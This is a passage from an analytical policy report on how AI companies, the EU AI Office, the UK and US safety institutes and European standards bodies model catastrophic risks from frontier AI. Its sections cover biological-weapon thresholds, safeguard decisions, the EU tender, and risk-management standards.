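This has the same structure as the sum for the hospital attacks, but Anthropic argues for each term mostly in words such as "very unlikely" and "low". It rates the overall misalignment risk as low, up from very low in February. Mowshowitz points out that these ratings seem to have no strict definitions, which makes it hard to say how much the risk rose. He also doubts that ruling out eight known pathways is much evidence against a ninth that nobody has thought of. Incompleteness is also a problem for SaferAI's list of nine cyberattack scenarios.

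Anthropic's weapons threat model is less formal, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes. The company describes an attacker, what stops that attacker today and how an AI model could remove the obstacle, but has a less explicit structure for combining these into an estimate.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies set thresholds for help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind's wording below comes from the third version of its framework, which it published in September 2025.

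| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for less skilled attackers | CB-1: significant help for people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon | High: meaningful help for novices with a basic relevant background to create a known biological or chemical threat | Uplift level 1: enough help for attackers with low to medium resources, in "reference scenarios", to add expected harm on a severe scale |
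| Threshold for skilled attackers | CB-2: a well-funded team can develop and use a novel weapon without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the AI model can produce a threat without human involvement | No separate threshold |
| Size of harm | CB-2: comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe" |
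| Compared with | CB-2: a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | High: the tools available in 2021 | Not stated in the threshold |

The providers' similar-looking thresholds for less skilled attackers measure different things. Anthropic's and OpenAI's measure how much an AI model helps an attacker, while Google DeepMind's measures how much expected harm the model adds, which also depends on the number of attackers. Suppose an AI model doubles a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. If ten novices try each year, the model adds one successful attack per thousand years. If a thousand try, it adds one every ten years. These cases could fall on different sides of Google DeepMind's threshold, but not of a threshold based on help to each attacker.

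Applying Google DeepMind's threshold properly requires a risk model that estimates the number of attackers. The threshold also relies on reference scenarios that it does not spell out. OpenAI's threshold is easier to apply using test results alone.

A company can also change its thresholds as its AI models approach them. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, saying that the new wording better matched the threat that concerned it. Mowshowitz thinks AI substituting for scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the new wording leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. He also expects companies to rewrite a threshold if an AI model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can at least see when it has changed a threshold and judge its reasons.

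### Testing and deciding on safeguards

Companies test an AI model to find out which thresholds it has reached. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that reports the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), by outside researchers, found that the published evidence relies on a small number of experts. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the researchers knew of, an RNA design task, comes from an earlier model's system card. They recommend more tests with human participants and independent risk assessments. CB-2 is hard to test because it concerns a skill that perhaps a few hundred people have, so few people are qualified to judge whether an AI model has it.

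Some tests depend on evidence that only the company has. To assess automated research, Anthropic built a test called CoBench from problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those an earlier model could solve reliably. An internal model called Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8% of the remaining problems. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. SaferAI's experts had to estimate a similar link between test scores and real-world capability for cyberattacks, but Anthropic can compare its estimate with its own daily work.

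Providers require safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. At OpenAI, a model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. Staff document the safeguards in a report, an internal advisory group reviews it, and the company's leaders make the decision. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar process that ends in an explicit judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

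For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It also limits who can be exempted from them, pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights (the files needed to run it) from theft. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls required at each future level. Anthropic later found these lists too rigid and now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like, and thinks third parties should ideally decide whose arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own arguments are adequate.

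### The case for provider risk models

The best reason to leave risk modelling to providers is that they can examine an AI model before anyone else. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its staff use it, so it could cause some kinds of harm without reaching the market. An outside body could assess such a model only if the company gave it access.

Providers can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, had shown significant advances. The company had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A public body that needed a month of expert interviews for each update could not have responded that fast. But a quick review can be less thorough. Anthropic reviews AI models before its own staff use them widely,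 but Mowshowitz reports that this review is much shorter than the later one and relies mostly on tests of earlier versions.

Companies also see how people misuse their products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. Such cases can help risk modelers estimate how many people try to cause harm and learn what help they ask for. The count is partial because the company sees only its own users and may miss the most careful ones.

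A provider should also know the most about its safeguards, but it may not notice when they fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on contractor traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The August Risk Report disclosed the gap. An outside modeller would probably have assumed that the classifiers covered this traffic, but Anthropic had the information to know that they didn't.

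Safeguards and access also differ between products, so a provider can fit its risk model to each one. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, and deploys another model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards. A risk model based only on an AI model's capabilities would leave out the effect of these choices.

The last argument is that requiring a company to explain how its AI model could cause harm makes its engineers think about the problem while they can still change the design. If a regulator supplied the entire risk model, the company could meet its requirements and blame the regulator for anything left out. But making companies responsible for their own risk models does not ensure that they are honest, and firms in other industries have understated risk in models they controlled.

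### What outsiders can see

Most outsiders have to judge this work from published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt to grade these documents, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

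The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a good framework states the probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. It then pairs measurable signs of danger with measurable standards for safeguards. For example, a company might commit to blocking 99% of dangerous requests if its AI model passes a certain virology test. A risk model has to show why the safeguard in each pair would keep the risk within the company's limit.

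Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
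| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low figures in the right-hand column for identifying and analysing risk suggest companies could not fix these areas just by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues think the methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be developed, whereas companies can borrow governance practices from other industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for risks they had not already identified.

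These grades warrant some caution. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, which advocates this kind of risk modelling, and one of them was the lead author of the framework the criteria follow. A company that managed risk well by another method could score badly. Companies also get credit for written commitments, regardless of their quality or whether the company keeps them. The study predates Anthropic's rewritten policy and first Risk Report, both from February 2026.

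A company with a low score may still have a risk model that it keeps private to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares eight AI companies with the Code, lists a published framework for only five. The other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, may have done more analysis than they have published. The law may also discourage disclosure. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a precise public promise is riskier than a vague one.

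Others can find out whether a company has a good unpublished risk model if the company lets someone examine it. METR read non-public material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. This was a weakness in Anthropic's reasoning, not only in what it had published.

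Such reviews are still uncommon. Anthropic requires one only when a report involves its most capable models and the company has redacted the public version so heavily that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, can also request a review but did not do so for the August report. At least 200 employees receive the full text and have a chance to object. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Providers' Model Reports give the AI Office more information than the public receives.

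### Baselines and competitors' models

A company's estimate of the harm its AI model adds depends on what it compares the model with. Suppose a group of attackers has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with AI models already on the market and a 5% chance with a new one. The new model adds four percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but one compared with the existing models. Both figures are correct, but a company that reports only the one-point increase will make its model look much safer.

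The choice of baseline matters even more over many releases. If the annual chance of a catastrophic attack starts at 0.1%, and a rule allows each new model to raise the current risk by up to a tenth, then 20 releases that each raise it by the full tenth would bring the chance to almost 0.7%. That is nearly seven times the original risk, even though every company followed the rule. If the limit were instead measured from a fixed baseline of 0.1%, the second release would already break it.

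Comparing a company's AI model with competitors' models can even make the company appear to add no risk. If two companies offer equally dangerous AI models, withdrawing either one leaves attackers with the other. Each company can truthfully report that its own model makes no difference, although the two together are responsible for all the added risk.

Anthropic has a serious argument for considering competitors. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever others do, though it must still report that risk. If it decides to proceed partly because competitors pose similar risks, it must also publish a comparison with their models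 and safeguards and explain how this affected its decision. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Under a similar clause, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. The conditions in both frameworks reduce this danger, but each company decides for itself whether it has met them.

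The AI Office discussed such "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories of the Code on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), it told them to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. How far this limits providers depends on what the Office accepts as exceptional, since intense competition is normal in this industry.

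The Code's comparison with a "safe reference model" carries less of this risk because that model, unlike a competitor's, must itself be acceptably safe. A reference risk model could likewise hold every company to one fixed baseline, and show both the combined risk from all their models and how much each contributes.

### The industry's own taxonomy

The companies have made some effort to find common ground. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* in June 2025. It groups the main risks into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI models. It also describes how companies set thresholds for these risks.

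Shared categories make it easier to find the corresponding parts of different frameworks and to see when a company has left something out, but they do not make the results comparable. The three companies' biological thresholds all fit under the Forum's first heading, although their attackers, baselines and measures of harm differ. The taxonomy also lets each company choose its own scenarios and units.

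## How the AI Office and safety institutes build reference models

A public body could go further than the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy by building a reference risk model that sets common scenarios, baselines and units. The AI Office has begun this work by hiring contractors to model five kinds of harm. The British and American government institutes that test AI models have mainly offered companies guidance on building their own risk models.

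### What the AI Office is buying

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, cites three articles of the AI Act. Under Article 89 the AI Office monitors whether providers comply, under Article 92 it can evaluate AI models, and under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The contractors provide technical help with these tasks.

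The tender is worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* notes. The tender has six separate contracts, or "lots". SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by an adviser on EU procurement, lists the budget for each:

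| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI models | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing AI models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

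Lots 1 to 4 match the four risks that every signatory of the Code must consider. The work is broadly similar across the five risk lots, though its scope varies. In several workshops, contractors and the AI Office produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds. The contractors then develop new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with these tools. The AI Office can also order one-off work, such as uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts attack an AI model to find its weaknesses. The contractors regularly brief the AI Office on new AI models, incidents, safeguards and techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities.

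An invented example shows why the risk model comes before the tests. Suppose a workshop breaks a novice's biological attack into three steps, which succeed 50%, 5% and 40% of the time without AI, so 1% of attempts succeed overall. The participants set the threshold at three times that rate, or 3%. If an AI model helps only with the middle step, it reaches the threshold when it raises that step's success rate from 5% to 15%. The evaluators then know which skill to test and can look for the score that corresponds to 15%. But if the model also raises the first step's success rate from 50% to 75%, 10% at the middle step is enough to reach the threshold. Evaluators who set a pass mark for each test separately would miss this combined effect.

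The thresholds are the most sensitive output of these workshops because contractors have no authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. The AI Office would need to adopt the thresholds itself and defend them publicly before it could rely on them much in challenging a provider.

### The contractors

At least two of the winning consortia have announced their members. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), published on 2 February, describes a three-year project led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and specialises in red-teaming. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which built the cyber risk models described earlier. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise in CBRN threats, and Equistamp for building the tests. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor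 for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

For the biological work, SecureBio (2026) says it will add established tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's framework and write new ones for threat scenarios that existing tests do not cover. It will also measure how well human experts do on the tests, which will give models' scores a point of comparison. However, a model's outscoring virologists on a test does not show that it can help a novice in a laboratory.

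The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the collaborators as TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. The team will develop an approach to risk modelling, tools for identifying and assessing risks, and a "technical compliance toolkit". Technopolis also helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it should know what providers must do to follow the Code.

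Before the tender closed, SamuelK complained that the usual consultancies won the EU's AI contracts because they knew the paperwork, while organisations with expertise in AI safety did not apply. The CBRN result partly addresses that complaint, but the pool of specialists is small. SaferAI and GovAI have both published assessments of how AI companies manage risk, and now help build a risk model for the companies' supervisor. This makes good use of scarce expertise, but it can spread one group's assumptions widely, and a contractor that also works for AI companies could have a conflict of interest.

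### What is public and what providers must use

No risk model from the tender appears to be public yet, nearly a year after work on the sociotechnical lot began. The Commission has published related material. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from October, interprets the Code's provisions on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and includes a checklist. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about outside evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises a paper, co-written by AI Office staff, on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without overburdening providers. These documents could help a provider organise its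 risk assessment, but none of them supplies scenarios or parameters for a risk model.

The notice describes only the new evaluation tools as private. It makes sense to keep test questions from the companies whose AI models are being tested. Much of the rest of a risk model is less sensitive, so the AI Office could publish it while keeping the tests private. It has not announced whether it will.

Providers have no duty to adopt the contractors' risk models, since the Code requires signatories only to take such material into account. But under the tender, the AI Office will use the risk models to decide what to test and which results are concerning. Suppose a provider rates its AI model's cyber risk as moderate, while the AI Office's risk model puts it above the threshold. Disagreeing would not in itself break a rule, but the provider could expect questions, perhaps an evaluation under Article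 92, and eventually a request to add safeguards under Article 93. An unpublished risk model could therefore affect a company that had never seen it, which is a good reason to publish at least the scenarios and main assumptions, so that companies can find mistakes before the AI Office relies on them.

### Pooled forecasts and manipulation scenarios

The AI Office has also discussed shared material with the Code's signatories, which it meets in a Signatory Taskforce. In March 2026, the Taskforce discussed a standard set of forecasting questions that each provider would answer, with the answers then pooled and anonymised. It also discussed how to specify scenarios for harmful manipulation.

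Forecasts would supply only a small part of a risk model. A typical question might be when an AI model will first solve 90% of a named set of hacking tasks. The answers would give the AI Office some warning of when a provider might reach its next risk tier, or when a test will become too easy to be useful. They wouldn't show how much harm would follow. But unlike most numbers in a risk model, forecasts can soon be checked against events.

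Pooling forecasts should make companies more willing to answer, since a company's precise forecast could reveal what it expects from an unreleased AI model. But with so few companies at the frontier, pooling may not hide their answers well. If three providers answer a question and the average is 10 months, a provider that answered 16 can work out that its two rivals averaged 7. With only two providers, it could work out its rival's exact answer. Adding outside forecasters to the pool would make individual companies' answers harder to infer.

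Outsiders would also help offset providers' incentive to forecast late dates. A provider has this incentive if it expects stricter duties at the next tier, and anonymity protects it from embarrassment if it is wrong. The AI Office could address this by privately recording which company made each forecast and scoring each company's record. It would need questions that anyone can settle later. "When will AI significantly help attackers?" would not work, because companies could argue indefinitely about what "significantly" means.

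Manipulation scenarios are harder to write than hacking scenarios. A hacker has either broken into a network or hasn't, but political persuasion is often legal, and its effects are hard to separate from everything else that influences voters.

A usable scenario would have to specify at least who is trying to manipulate whom, through what channel, for how long and with what result. In an invented example, a campaign messages a million voters and persuades 0.1% of them to stay at home. Losing those 1,000 votes could change the result of an election decided by 500 votes but not one decided by 50,000, even though the AI model is equally persuasive in both cases. Two companies that did not specify the margin could run the same test and reach opposite conclusions about the harm. A fraud scenario, in which a chatbot befriends pensioners and asks for their savings, would need different details and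 a different measure of harm.

The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on either idea. According to CADE's summary, the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered other matters, including clauses about competitors' AI models, copyright, and the analysis of how people use AI models after release. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), a German report on the meeting, dates the AI Office's account to 3 August and links the discussion of usage data to Measure 3.5 of the Code. Such data could improve a risk model by showing how often at least a provider's own customers attempt a particular kind of misuse. The manipulation scenarios may still come from the tender, since the Lot 4 contractors have to produce some. If so, the companies' views from March would be one input among several, and the AI Office would still control the result.

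### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both study how people could misuse advanced AI. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, issued a second draft of its guidance on misuse in January 2025. The draft advises developers to work out who might misuse an AI model and how, measure the risk before release and watch for misuse afterwards. Its appendices cover cyber, chemical and biological misuse. In February 2025 AISI published principles for testing safeguards against misuse. A developer that follows them states which attackers its safeguards must stop and gathers evidence that they do.

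Both documents are voluntary and leave developers to write their own threat models. Like the Code's instructions on risk modelling, they do not make companies' estimates comparable.

The British government has hired an outside organisation, SaferAI, to review its institute's risk assessment methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology awarded the £63,542.92 contract, titled "Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies", on 2 October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). It did so without a competition, on the grounds that only one supplier could do the work for technical reasons. The contract notice does not list the methods under review or specify whether the findings will be public.

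Such a review is a useful precedent, because a government body that asks companies to justify their risk assessments should be able to justify its own. The price probably covered a few months of work by one or two people, enough to find gaps in a method but not to rebuild its estimates. SaferAI also has its own approach to risk modelling, so a reviewer with a different approach might notice different problems.

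The British institute had a much wider choice of suppliers when it bought evaluation work. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a contract notice from July 2025, records 18 bids. The comparison is imperfect, because the department did not invite rival bids for the methods review. Still, it is consistent with the EU tender, where a risk-modelling specialist joined a larger team of testers. Governments can probably find people to test AI models more easily than people to estimate what the results mean for society.

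The American centre, CAISI, also buys in expertise. SecureBio describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. The two governments may therefore use related tests from the same supplier, which would make their results easier to compare but would also make both likely to miss the same risks.

American policy in late 2026 gives more of the work to companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports on a meeting between the White House and six companies that had signed an accord with it, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their AI models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The milestones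 the White House announced did not include a common risk model. Without one, an auditor could check whether a company had followed its own procedures, but could not check those procedures against shared scenarios.

According to Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), the EU, British and American bodies belong to a ten-member international network, where they can coordinate on evaluation methods. He argues that the EU should specify its requirements clearly enough for an evaluator in one country to produce results that a regulator in another can interpret. Common test methods would help with that, but would not determine how many attackers to assume or how much risk to accept. AISI also hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews what researchers know about AI risks, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). The report could inform the assumptions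 in a reference risk model.

### Staff and money

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to figures from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. If the unit divided 40 people equally among the tender's five risk areas, each area would have eight, who would also have to read Model Reports, run evaluations and help with investigations. Eight is a reasonable number for checking contractors' work, but few for building and maintaining detailed risk models on their own.

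The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings for enforcement staff in 2027, if the budget allows. The posts are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technical specialists. The technical profiles include experts in each of the four risks the Code specifies and people who can do forecasting and scenario analysis, which are the right skills for building a reference risk model. Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes many of the field's experts, though contractors can bring in some of them.

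The tender's budget is small for the number of tasks it covers. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, the €1.8 million for CBRN would pay for 12 person-years of work, or four people for three years, shared among six organisations. They must model four kinds of weapon, develop tests, attack AI models to find weaknesses and brief the Commission on new developments.

Careful expert estimates would use much of such a budget. With SaferAI's method, nine experts working half-time for a month on each of the nine cyber scenarios would put in about 40 months of full-time work. At the same assumed cost, that is a quarter of the work the €2 million cyber lot could buy. Repeating the estimates once, after AI models had become too capable for the tests to measure, would use another quarter. The contractors will probably have to concentrate on a few scenarios, use simulated experts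 for some estimates, or accept less precise numbers. A first reference risk model would be more useful if it covered a few scenarios with good evidence than if it covered many with guesses.

### Access to AI models

To estimate uplift, the AI Office needs either access to companies' AI models or test results it can trust. Before August 2026, it depended on what companies offered. Anthropic, for example, offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. The British and American institutes have also relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased AI models.

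The AI Office can now evaluate an AI model itself if a provider's documents are insufficient, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains. But occasional access gives only occasional measurements for a reference risk model. After an evaluation, a provider may use the AI model internally for months, change its safeguards or release a new version, and any of these can make the estimate of uplift out of date.

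An "embedded evaluation" can provide more continuous information. Independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to that of its employees, so they can examine internal AI models and documents and talk to staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January. The AI Office has not yet decided who would qualify as an evaluator, what evaluators could see and what they could publish. If it adopts the idea, the evaluators could supply the parameters that an outside modeller would otherwise have to guess.

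### Updates after the contracts end

The CBRN project should finish in early 2029 and the sociotechnical one at the end of 2028. Until then, the contractors' regular briefings should help the AI Office notice when a risk model needs revision. The tender notice does not assign anyone to maintain the risk models afterwards. The Commission could run another tender, but a new contractor might structure the risk models differently, which could make it hard for the AI Office to tell whether a change in estimated risk came from AI models or from the new method.

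AI Office staff could take over instead. The new enforcement staff would start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total, so someone hired in early 2027 would have to leave that role by early 2033. The Commission has also warned that recruitment depends on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. A reference risk model needs steadier support because its estimates of uplift go out of date quickly.

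The AI Office could reduce the problem while the contractors are still at work by requiring them to submit, with their final reports, the working risk models, including the calculations, the source of each parameter and the experts' reasons for their estimates. AI Office staff could then try updating one scenario without help before the contracts end. The serious incident reports that providers must send to the AI Office would give staff new evidence. Christoph sees such reports as a way to learn where earlier evaluations fell short and correct the baselines, provided that countries record incidents in compatible formats.

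## What European standards committees could supply

European standards bodies have written and updated technical standards for decades, so they are an obvious candidate to maintain a reference risk model once the AI Office's contracts end. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It writes the standards that support the AI Act. JTC 21 could help make providers' risk models comparable, but its current work does not cover systemic risks from general-purpose AI models. Its procedure also suits rules for managing risk much better than scenarios and numbers that need frequent revision.

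### From request to Official Journal

*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes how European standards are developed. The Commission asks for standards on particular parts of a law and sets a delivery date. The European standards bodies may refuse, but they usually accept even when they doubt they can meet the deadline. Experts in JTC 21's working groups then write a draft. They join through their national standards bodies, receive no pay from CEN or CENELEC and are not allowed to share working drafts. A draft moves on when the experts reach consensus.

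In the next stage, the enquiry, national bodies comment and vote on the draft. According to a presentation to the Council of the EU, these bodies also run the public consultations. Comments from different countries often conflict, and the working group can look for a compromise, reject a comment or drop the disputed material. If the national bodies accept the revised text in a formal vote, CEN and CENELEC publish it.

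A published standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission has assessed it against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. For AI, the Commission does this assessment with its own staff. It told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. The Commission can decline to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but otherwise has no power over the technical content. If JTC 21 wrote a reference risk model, the Commission could reject it for failing to meet the Act's requirements, but could not replace the committee's estimate of the number of attackers with its own.

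### What a presumption of conformity adds

A provider that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", so authorities and courts presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on standards, public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. The Commission calls this benefit unique to harmonised standards, so signatories of the Code do not get it.

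If the AI Office thought that a provider relying on the Code had left out an important attack scenario, the provider would have to explain why its scenarios were adequate. If the provider had instead followed a cited standard on how to choose scenarios, the AI Office would have to show that the provider still fell short of the Act. Providers therefore have good reason to want such a standard, and the AI Office has good reason to worry that it might be weak.

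### A mandate for a different part of the Act

JTC 21's mandate covers high-risk AI systems, not systemic risks from general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used where errors can seriously harm people, such as in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects for standards, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, all for high-risk systems.

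*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, confirms that the request excludes the obligations for general-purpose models. The standards should still work for high-risk systems that contain such a model. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model could therefore use them to check whether the tool treats applicants unfairly. The committee's task does not include assessing whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

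The Commission could widen that task, because the Act also provides for standardisation requests about general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Around the turn of 2026, the regulatory news service MLex reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was delaying such standards to test the Code first. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested them and was pointing providers to the Code instead, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026.

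Waiting is defensible, because there is still little evidence about which risk modelling methods work, and a standard could entrench poor ones. But it also means that no provider can gain a presumption of conformity for its handling of systemic risk. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, and most of its standards are unfinished. If the Commission has to replace the request, that would be a good time to reconsider its scope.

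### A standard for managing risk is not a risk model

The committee produces documents such as prEN 18228, its draft standard on risk management. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" a finished one.) The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), sets out a process for providers of AI systems. A provider describes its system's purpose and foreseeable misuse, then identifies hazards and risk scenarios. It estimates the probability and severity of harm and compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. It then adds controls, tests them, judges the remaining risk and monitors the system once it is on the market. It keeps records throughout in a risk management file.

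The draft leaves the contents of the risk model to the provider. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It gives examples of hazards and scenarios only in a non-binding annex.

Suppose two companies applied this process to the hospital attacks described earlier. One uses police data to estimate 200 attempts a year and puts the harm at €12 million. The other uses a survey to estimate 50 attempts and puts the harm at €3 million. Both document their sources and set their limit at €10 million. Only the first would have to reduce its risk, even if both had followed the process correctly and their AI models were identical. A reference risk model would give them a common figure, or at least a common range, for the number of attempts. A process standard would only ensure that a reviewer could find the figure each company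 used and its reasons for choosing it.

The draft's definition of "state of the art" is also less demanding than the Code's, which calls for work beyond best practice. In the draft, the term means what practitioners generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. The Commission's request uses almost the same definition. This is sensible for recruitment software, but if a later standard for general-purpose models adopted it, a provider could gain a presumption of conformity for risk modelling methods that fall short of the Code.

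### Which of the two a committee can produce

JTC 21 is well equipped to write a process standard but not to maintain a risk model. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have long experience and reliable laboratory tests. They think the experts writing standards for high-risk AI systems are unlikely to set similar numerical limits, because the systems are too varied and new. The Joint Research Centre likewise expects the risk management standard to define processes and outcomes, not specific measures for every system.

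Systemic risk involves few companies and mainly the Code's four specified risks, so the variety of systems is less of an obstacle, but the evidence is thinner. For example, experts may disagree by a factor of ten about how many people would attempt a biological attack. A risk model can represent that disagreement as a wide range of outcomes, while a committee that needs consensus on a text has more reason to leave the estimate out.

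A committee also could not count on keeping the step probabilities for a biological attack confidential, though the AI Office might be able to. The Commission's request cites a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Working drafts are confidential, but only until the standard is published, and that confidentiality has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness in November.

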